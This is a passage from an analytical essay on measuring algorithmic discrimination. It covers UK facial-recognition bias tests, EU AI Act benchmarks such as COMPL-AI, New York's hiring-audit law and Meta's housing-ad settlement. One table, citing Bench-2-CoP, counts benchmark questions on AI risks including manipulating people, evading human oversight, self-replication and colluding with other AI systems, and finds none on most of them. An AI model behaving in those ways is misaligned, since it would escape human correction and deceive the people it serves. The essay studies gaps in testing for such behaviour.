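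Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's police force, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and doubted that a court would accept it. Under the equality duty, a force can give due regard to bias and still choose the lower threshold. A claim of indirect discrimination would be harder to defend against if another product could find as many suspects with fewer wrong matches for minorities, and such a product may exist. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes the laboratory's test of an algorithm from Idemia, another manufacturer, intended for a new national service. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found everyone it should have and returned no wrong matches for any group.

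Even that result holds only for those thresholds and test images. A test with no errors can't prove that the error rate is zero. If testers ran 1,000 searches for a group and saw no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which is more than seven times the rate for white people in the Cognitec test.

The government published both tests in December 2025. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office. A minister said in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament's *Police*, 2025) that the Home Office had commissioned the Cognitec test so that police forces could assure themselves that they were meeting the equality duty. That is a sensible use of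 a test, but results for a setting that a force doesn't use can't give it that assurance.

The Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no significant bias at suitable settings and would try it out in 2026. But in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The government had said a week earlier that it planned to legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

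The inspectors' findings about people matter as much as those about software. The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigator to catch wrong matches. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Users also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a wrong match. To estimate the harm to innocent people, a tester would have to track what officers did after searches.

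### Testing the product as people use it

For the résumé screener, the official should ask for a test of the whole product, including the parser, the instructions to the model, the filters and the employer's cutoff. The test should use a sample of that employer's real applicants, because invented résumés may lack the foreign degrees and odd layouts that cause trouble. If employers can change the cutoff, the vendor should report results across the allowed range. Paired résumés are still useful for finding the cause of a gap, if they go through the same product with the same settings.

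Updates are a reason to repeat the test. Of three OpenAI models from 2023 to 2026, the first favored white names by 2.1 points, the second favored Black names by 0.6 points, and the third showed no clear gap. A vendor who replaced the first with the second would have reversed the bias, perhaps without noticing. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that parsers, models and thresholds change continually, while regulations assume that an annual audit is enough.

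Vendors can reasonably object that a full study after every change would cost too much. They could instead rerun a stored set of paired résumés automatically after each update, which costs little, and repeat the test on real applicants when the results change or when an employer changes a filter or cutoff. The official should record which model version, instructions and settings produced the 98 percent figure, and stop relying on it when any of them changes.

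## Can benchmarks show compliance with the EU AI Act?

The vendor of the résumé screener will have to formally declare that its product complies with the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk and imposes duties on bias, data and accuracy. Those duties are worded generally, and the technical standards that should make them concrete are unfinished. Researchers have tried to connect the Act to existing benchmarks. Their work shows that a benchmark score can support parts of a compliance case but leaves out most of what the law requires.

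### From a legal duty to a declaration of conformity

Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to examine its training, validation and test data for biases, including those that could "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a fairness metric, a maximum gap between groups or a minimum accuracy.

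Article 10 deals mainly with data. If a programmer wrote the career-gap rule into the screener by hand, examining the training data would not reveal it. Other parts of the Act partly address this by requiring the provider to manage risks to fundamental rights and document potentially discriminatory impacts.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. For hiring software, the provider does this itself, and no outside body has to test the product first. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures in the laws specific to those products.

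A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. This presumption applies to the AI Act and not to the equality directives, so a provider could follow every standard and still lose an indirect discrimination claim over the career-gap rule.

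The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### The unfinished standard on bias

A joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards. Its members spent three days on the bias draft, prEN 18283, in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by mid-June, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. prEN 18283 is still a draft, and the German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an edition dated November 2026.

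The draft's public description lists "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, but gives no metric or threshold. "Measures" could mean formulas or corrective steps. The companion draft on data is more explicit, since ETUC reports that it defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The draft on risk management lets the provider set the limit on acceptable risk. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

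The description of the bias draft also says that the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", and the trade union bulletin likewise describes the subject as bias that they do not intend. This is worrying because an employer who deliberately rejects people with career gaps could argue that the resulting disparity between women and men follows from the specification and so falls outside the standard. Indirect discrimination in EU law does not depend on intent, so a standard with that limit would miss a central part of what the law forbids. But the description also says the draft applies "in the context of the AI Act", which may rule out the argument, since Article 10 refers to prohibited discrimination whether or not anyone wanted it.

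Work on the other standards suggests that a final text may take a while. The draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. A formal vote closed in June, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the standard as unpublished and not harmonised. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if the earlier public consultation, called the enquiry, had a positive result. The committee would then address any comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, CEN and CENELEC may publish it with a flaw that an equality organization spotted during the enquiry.

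### How COMPL-AI turns the Act into scores

Without a finished standard, a provider might turn to COMPL-AI, a free test suite for language models from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) start from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not impose duties, so they also draw on the binding articles. They derive eighteen technical requirements and find benchmarks for twelve. The principle of human oversight yields no requirement for a model tested on its own. Explainability is a requirement without a benchmark, because no adequate test exists.

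A benchmark does not always produce a useful result. When Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, they could not check whether the training data was suitable because they had no access to it. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none came with a watermark for its text. Every model also got a perfect score of 1 for protecting personal data, which the researchers attribute to a weak test. They checked whether the models had memorized certain email addresses without knowing what was in the training data.

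The principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" shows how the legal content shrinks at each step.

| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | Include diverse actors, promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoid discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that the law prohibits | |
| Two technical requirements | Absence of bias and absence of discrimination | Diverse actors, equal access and the positive aims, and the question of what the law prohibits |
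| Five benchmarks | RedditBias, BBQ and BOLD for bias; DecodingTrust and FaiRLLM for discrimination | Hiring and other high-risk uses, possible justifications, and the software around the model |
| A score from 0 to 1 for each benchmark | The size of the differences | Which group does worse |
| Averages | One number for the principle | Which test went badly, and which tests nobody ran |

The three bias tests are about language. RedditBias checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a hostile sentence when it is about one group than when it is about another. BBQ consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers, and BOLD compares the tone of the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. The two discrimination tests are further from the legal concept of discrimination than their label suggests.

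DecodingTrust is the test in which a model predicts who has a high income. COMPL-AI scores it as

1 − (D + E)/2

where D is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. E is the difference between the sexes in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. Suppose that 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women really are high earners. A model that predicted every income correctly would have a D of 0.20 and an E of 0, so it would score 0.90. A model that answered "no" for everybody would score a perfect 1.00, because this part of the suite ignores accuracy. Two of the 12 models, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B, did score 1.00, and the score alone cannot show whether they were fair or merely gave everyone the same answer.

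In the FaiRLLM test, the model recommends 20 films by a given director. The tester then repeats the request with a detail about the user, such as religion or race, and divides the number of films that appear on both lists by the number of different films across the two lists. Two lists that share ten films score 10/30, or 0.33. GPT-4 Turbo's final score was 0.13. But discrimination law requires a disadvantage, and a Muslim user who gets a different selection of one director's films is not obviously worse off. The test also counts changes linked to the user's occupation, which EU equality law does not protect.

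The two tests don't appear to rank models similarly, since their published scores for the 12 models have a rank correlation of about −0.1. COMPL-AI still averages them, so GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 0.88 and 0.13 become 0.50 for absence of discrimination. Averaging that with 0.86 for absence of bias gives 0.68 for the whole principle. When all five tests run, the film recommendation test has a quarter of the weight in the principle's score and BBQ has a sixth.

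Missing tests can change the ranking. Guldimann and colleagues have no RedditBias result for GPT-4 Turbo, so they averaged its other two bias scores. Llama 3 70B has results for all three tests and scored 0.65 for the principle, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo had matched Llama's RedditBias score of 0.60, its average would have been about 0.64, below Llama's.

The overall score is the plain average of the scores for five principles. Guldimann and colleagues defend this on the ground that the Act never ranks its requirements. That supports weighting the requirements equally, but it doesn't show that a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A model that scored 0 for non-discrimination and 1 for everything else would get 0.80 overall, higher than 10 of the 12 models actually scored. For a law that requires a provider to meet every duty, the lowest score is a better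 fit than the average.

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" for the Act and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. They also say they cannot translate its scores into statements about compliance until official standards exist. The suite serves their aims, which were to help developers find weaknesses and to show where better tests are needed.

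### A bank's cutoffs

Anyone who uses such scores to approve a product has to add a cutoff. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes a dashboard built on COMPL-AI for reviewers at the French bank BNP Paribas. The dashboard sorts scores into bands with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70, and the paper calls these boundaries "policy choices", not properties of the Act. It also reports, based on documentation as of August 2026, that COMPL-AI still has eighteen requirements and benchmarks for twelve of them.

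The bank's reviewers also see a headline figure called the Trust Factor. It combines toxicity, privacy, robustness and resistance to cyberattacks, but gives no weight to bias or discrimination. Quériaux and colleagues present it as an aid to navigation rather than a verdict, though a busy manager could easily treat it as one.

In one review at the bank, someone asked about the basis for a score of 0.50 on disclosing that the user was talking to an AI. Staff had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers behind it. If five of the ten were right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent, which overlaps all three bands. The dashboard makes such details easier to find. In a small trial with ten people, mostly research staff, it cut the average time to answer a question about the results from 56 seconds to 30. This helps reviewers read a score correctly but does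 not make the score stronger evidence of legal compliance.

### Which risks the benchmark questions cover

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A code of practice describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties and lists capabilities and tendencies that may lead to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared that list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which major developers commonly report. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the items from the list it tested, after checking on a sample of 597 questions that its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

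| Item in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
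| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Coming into conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The gaps in this list are a failure of content coverage, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses these results as an example of the same problem. Even if a model answered all 194,955 questions correctly, its developer would have no evidence about whether it evades oversight.

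These six benchmarks do have the gap, but Caban goes too far in applying it to all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that appears in their own survey of developers and that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests from outside specialists. The study therefore shows that scores on familiar public benchmarks are not enough, but it does not show how well developers test for dangerous capabilities overall.

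Some of the labels are doubtful too. The model labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It gave the hallucination label to the same number of questions, which suggests that it applied the two labels together. This matters because the harmful-use label accounts for more than half of the 3,396 questions that the study counts toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, while only 17 questions are directly about such threats.

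Coverage of harmful manipulation, the study's best-covered risk, also looks weaker than reported. Prandi and colleagues report that 88 percent of the questions bear on it, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias, which they count as parts of the risk. Only 642 questions, 0.3 percent of the total, are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people, so a regulator who saw only the 88 percent figure would overestimate how well the risk is tested.

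Even the 56,249 questions on bias cover a narrow range of subjects. BBQ supplies 96 percent of them. It deals with nine characteristics in a mainly Western setting and has no questions about selecting job applicants. A large number of questions is therefore poor evidence of coverage unless someone has compared their subjects with the decision the regulator has to make.

Coverage is only one problem with using benchmarks as legal evidence. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 meta-review of about 100 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues also describe poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, and developers who game the results. Several of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, so the Commission's own researchers have warned it against accepting benchmark scores at face value.

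### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable?

Standards would make scores easier to trust by limiting some of the choices behind them. Guldimann and colleagues want standards to specify what each legal requirement means, how to run the tests and how to interpret the results. Vendors would then know what to prepare, and regulators could compare products tested in the same way. A common method would also stop vendors from choosing the benchmark on which their product scores best. Small companies that can't afford lawyers to interpret "appropriate" may gain the most.

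The objection is that a standard on bias can't be purely technical, because someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. The judges in *Seymour-Smith* were divided on how large a gap to tolerate. Committee members lack the democratic legitimacy of judges and regulators, and they work largely out of public view. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the process, it noted that the Commission had refused to share the committee's minutes with the public, citing data protection and copyright.

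The committee has a group devoted to inclusiveness and has surveyed its participants, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied. The survey can identify some imbalances, but it can't reach people who lack the time or money to take part in the committee. Access to the finished standards is also a concern, since standards organizations usually sell them. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ordered the disclosure of four standards, mostly on toy safety, because of an overriding public interest. That ruling should help people read the bias standard once the Commission cites it, but by then the committee will have made the important choices.

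Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, has raised a concern about missing thresholds. This is partly at odds with the objection that committees should not make value judgments, because setting a threshold is one. But if a standard omits the threshold, the judgment falls to the vendor, which has the most to gain from a lenient limit. For example, if a standard required the vendor to measure the gap between women and men but let it set its own limit, the vendor could decide that a gap of 30 percentage points was acceptable, assess itself against that limit and claim the presumption of conformity.

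A single European threshold for every system would also be a poor solution, since the same gap can be trivial in film recommendations and serious in hiring. It would be better for the committee to specify how to sample applicants, calculate the gap and report its uncertainty, which requires technical expertise. A public authority could then set limits for particular uses after hearing from the people affected.

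The AI Act lets the Commission issue its own rules, called common specifications, if harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers that follow these rules get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would consider using this power to replace deficient standards. For hiring software, the Commission could set the largest gap in selection rates between groups that a vendor may leave without a justification.

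## What happens when a law or a settlement fixes the measure itself?

Two American authorities have written a measure of discrimination into a binding text. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. Most of the employers that researchers checked had published nothing. The US Justice Department and Meta agreed in a settlement on a formula for how evenly Meta's software distributes housing ads, and on scores that Meta had to reach. Meta reached them, but an independent experiment found that its method also reduced the number of people who saw an ad.

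### New York's audit has no pass mark

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion, if the output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's 2023 rules, the output does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The résumé screener is covered if an employer simply interviews whoever scores highest, but probably not if recruiters weigh the score equally with a cover letter.

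An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women. It need not cover age or disability. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median.

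No ratio, however low, violates Local Law 144. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in an ordinary discrimination suit. The rules also leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

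### What a published ratio can hide

The median is a poor cutoff for comparing groups if employers interview only the best candidates. If two equally large groups had average scores a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the audit would report a ratio of 0.82. But an employer whose cutoff score admitted only the top tenth of the higher-scoring group to interviews would have a ratio of 0.63.

Applicants may also decline to state their race. The auditor then leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply, and the software selects 250 and 175 of them, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose also that 200 of the Black applicants skip the question, and the software selects only 40 of them, perhaps because they left other fields blank too. The auditor then counts 135 selections among the remaining 300 Black applicants, and the published ratio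 is 0.90.

The rules don't require a separate ratio for each job, and pooling jobs can hide a disparity completely.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Customer service | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Both together | 110 of 500 (22%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but the published ratio is perfect because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling had the opposite effect in the Berkeley admissions figures, where it created a gap that mostly disappeared within departments.

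Auditors may also pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each have the same number of male and female applicants, and each selects 40 percent of the men. Nine of them select 38 percent of the women and the tenth selects 20 percent. The pooled ratio is about 0.9, and the tenth employer can post that figure on its website even though its own ratio is 0.50. Pooling is useful because small employers have too few applicants for a stable ratio. It would do less damage if large employers also had to publish their own figures.

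An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which could be nearly 2,000 people in a pool of 100,000 applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits published under the law and list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the areas that need attention. Their company has a commercial interest because it makes software for such audits, but the examples above suggest the concern is justified.

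### Few employers published anything

Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, a decision the law leaves to them. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. That could mean that New York's hiring software is mostly fair, or that employers with worse figures found reasons not to publish.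 Employers have a motive to avoid publishing a low ratio because, although Local Law 144 doesn't penalize it, an applicant's lawyer could use it to start building a case.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular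 trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

These figures all concern paperwork. Since no ratio breaches the law, even perfect enforcement would show only that employers had conducted audits, published the results and given notice. The department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law was still in force in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) included the audit in a briefing on AI and employment.

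### Meta's formula for housing ads

The Meta case arose under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, alleging among other things that Meta's algorithms for choosing who sees a housing ad relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta denied liability and settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's other terms mattered more.

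An ad can reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser targets everyone. Each time Meta can show a user an ad, its software runs an auction among the ads targeted at that user. Each ad's value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. If the software predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad, that ad wins more auctions for women.

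The settlement required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers the bid while an ad is running so that the people who see the ad more closely resemble those it could have reached. The part that adjusts bids doesn't receive a user's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used them.

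"Variance" here is not the statistician's measure of spread. It compares two sets of shares. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw. The actual audience is counted in impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. With eᵢ as a group's share of the eligible audience and aᵢ as its share of the impressions, the formula is:

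variance = ½ × Σ |eᵢ − aᵢ|

Suppose the eligible audience is 50 percent white, 20 percent Hispanic, 20 percent Black and 10 percent other, and the impressions are 62, 16, 14 and 8 percent. The differences are 12, 4, 6 and 2 points. The variance is half their sum, or 12 percent, which is the share of impressions that would have to move to another group for the two audiences to match. Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas, which introduces errors.

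The parties also agreed on coverage targets, the shares of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10 percent and of 5 percent. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the target for race at the 5 percent limit went from 48.5 to 52.6 to 56.8 percent of ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

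| Limit on variance | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. The two sides negotiated the target percentages, so the results show that Meta kept its agreement but don't show that any particular ad was lawful. The targets allowed up to a fifth of the ads to exceed the 10 percent limit for race by any amount.

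### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed it and pays it, and the Justice Department had to consent. For each ad, Guidehouse received the number of impressions in each group and recalculated the variance. Its results matched all eight of Meta's coverage figures, which is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but the recalculation cannot show whether the counts were right.

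Guidehouse also tested how Meta draws samples and estimates race, using 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads. This is a better check because it covers steps that are not visible in the totals. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60 percent and left out the random noise that Meta adds for privacy, the share of invented ads within the 5 percent limit fell from 54.1 to 52.2 percent. The share within the 10 percent limit rose by about the same amount.

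Meta beat the 5 percent race target by seven points in the summer of 2024, so a two-point shift would not have mattered then. But an earlier Guidehouse report put coverage in the last months of 2023 at 58.8 percent, against a target of 56.8. If real ads behaved like the invented ones, a different but defensible cutoff could have erased nearly all of that margin. A regulator that fixes a threshold therefore also has to fix the steps for calculating the result.

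### Did more people see the ads?

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside by buying ads. The researchers ran each ad twice, once labeled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and its audience came from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and sex. Half of the 36 pairs were for measuring race and half for sex.

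Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10 percent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 percent. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 ads without the system.

These results are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience's shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment shows that the system made very different ads, such as golf and hair products, reach similar audiences, but not whether those were the audiences the settlement called for.

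On average, ads with the system on also reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per 1,000 people reached. The exact figures are uncertain because the copies ran on different random audiences, to keep them from competing with each other, and because the housing label might affect delivery in other ways. For the hair product, which the software tends to show to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, Black and white or female and male, in four of six comparisons. Lawyers and philosophers call this leveling down, which means making groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving anything to the other.

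Imana and colleagues give convincing evidence that a cheaper method could have avoided this loss. When they split the same $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they reached more people in every group in the vast majority of comparisons. Housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by protected traits. Meta could do it for them using its estimates of race, but spending money by race so openly might invite a claim of disparate treatment.

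### Why optimizing for a number weakens it as evidence

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. A measure may track a construct well while nobody is trying to change the measured value. Once a company has to reach a certain value, it looks for the cheapest way to do so, which may not involve the construct at all.

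Suppose the eligible audience for a housing ad is half Black and half white, and the uncorrected software shows the ad once to each of 600 Black people and 400 white people. There are several ways to reduce the variance to zero.

| What the software does | Black people reached | White people reached | Impressions (Black / white) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 600 / 400 | 10% |
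| Moves impressions between groups | 500 | 500 | 500 / 500 | 0% |
| Shows the ad to fewer Black people | 400 | 400 | 400 / 400 | 0% |
| Shows the ad again to half of the white people | 600 | 400 | 600 / 600 | 0% |

Of the three corrections, only moving impressions between groups shows the ad to additional white people, but the formula scores all three the same. Imana and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has zero variance by sex. Before the settlement, nobody had a reason to deliver an ad this way, so low variance was decent evidence that an ad had reached both groups. This evidence became weaker when Meta began adjusting bids to lower the variance.

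The coverage targets allow something similar because they count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues had no data on the size of housing ads, so they used about 33,000 political ads instead. If a platform exempted the largest 19 percent of those ads, as the 81 percent target for race would permit, 79 percent of all impressions would go uncorrected. Choosing the exempt ads at random would exempt only 19 percent of impressions.

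Nothing suggests that Meta did this. In all four rows of Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did better than the full set of ads. That is mild evidence against it, although 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign. Guidehouse already receives the impression count for each ad, so it could settle the question by reporting coverage separately for large and small campaigns.

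The fall in reach doesn't prove the measure invalid. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination but doesn't guarantee that anyone sees an ad, so Meta's defenders could fairly argue that leveling down meets the law's minimum and that the lost reach is only a business cost. But the public celebrated the settlement as a way to widen access to housing and jobs, and a Black family that sees fewer housing ads than before has gained nothing from the equality. Anyone who cites the coverage figures as evidence of wider access also needs evidence about reach.

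The same thing could happen with the résumé screener. Its career-gap rule passes 60 percent of women and 90 percent of men, a ratio of 0.67. If the official required a ratio of 0.80, the employer could comply by rejecting more men until only 75 percent passed. No more women would get interviews, and the men rejected to meet the ratio would have a good claim of disparate treatment.

Local Law 144 has produced a different distortion. The law sets no target for the ratio, so employers have less reason to change their software to improve it, but they have a reason to avoid being counted and the discretion to do so. Meta, by contrast, had to report on housing ads whatever the results, but it could choose how to lower the variance. A regulator who fixes a measure should therefore expect pressure on it wherever the law or settlement leaves the company a choice.

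### The case for fixing a measure anyway

A binding target can change what a company does. Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where no agreement fixed the thresholds. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under the housing, job and credit labels. With the housing label, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. With the job and credit labels, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the system. One ad repeated three times can't establish how job ads fare in general, but the results suggest that the same technology did much less where Meta had no binding target.

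Fixed measures are also quick to apply. The judges in *Seymour-Smith* took years to decide whether a gap of about eight points was large enough. Guidehouse could check Meta's results within a month of receiving them, and both sides would have seen a shortfall of even one point. Companies benefit too. Meta, for example, knew nearly a year ahead what it had to achieve by the end of 2023.

A published formula also makes it easier for outsiders to find its faults. The main experiment used 72 ads with a combined budget of $1,440, and it revealed a problem that the official reviews could not have detected because they included no data on cost. Imana and colleagues could then propose more precise repairs than critics of a vague duty to be fair could have. They suggested counting people instead of impressions, applying the coverage targets separately to large and small campaigns, and not letting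 total delivery fall.

These advantages last only as long as someone keeps the measure in force and revises it. The settlement, the court's oversight and Meta's duty to report were all due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's list of reviews, last updated in January 2025, runs only through the summer of 2024, and there appears to be no public account of whether Meta has kept to the thresholds since the settlement ended. If Meta has relaxed them, the job and credit ads give some idea of what to expect.

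For the résumé screener, the official could set a minimum impact ratio and also require figures that the vendor gets no credit for improving, such as the number of people from each group who get interviews at each employer. If the ratio rises and more women get interviews, the ratio is probably still measuring what the official cares about. But if it rises while women's interviews stay flat, the official should find out how the vendor raised it before renewing the approval.

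## Where has the law already required proof that a test is valid?

A regulator who asked for evidence of validity would be following precedent. Since 1978, US agencies have expected an employer whose hiring test disadvantages a protected group to produce a study showing that the test is valid. This duty may not last, because the Justice Department declared it unlawful in June 2026. Since 2025, a European code of practice has asked developers of the most capable AI models for similar evidence for their safety evaluations.

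In American employment law, an employer's test, such as an aptitude exam or a résumé screener, is valid if it measures fitness for the job. The impact ratio only helps decide whether the employer needs a validity study, and the rules don't require anyone to show that the ratio itself measures discrimination.

### A duty that starts with a disparity

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule, treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They accept three kinds of study:

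| Kind of study | What it must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance | Salespeople with higher test scores sell more |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work | A typing test for a typist |
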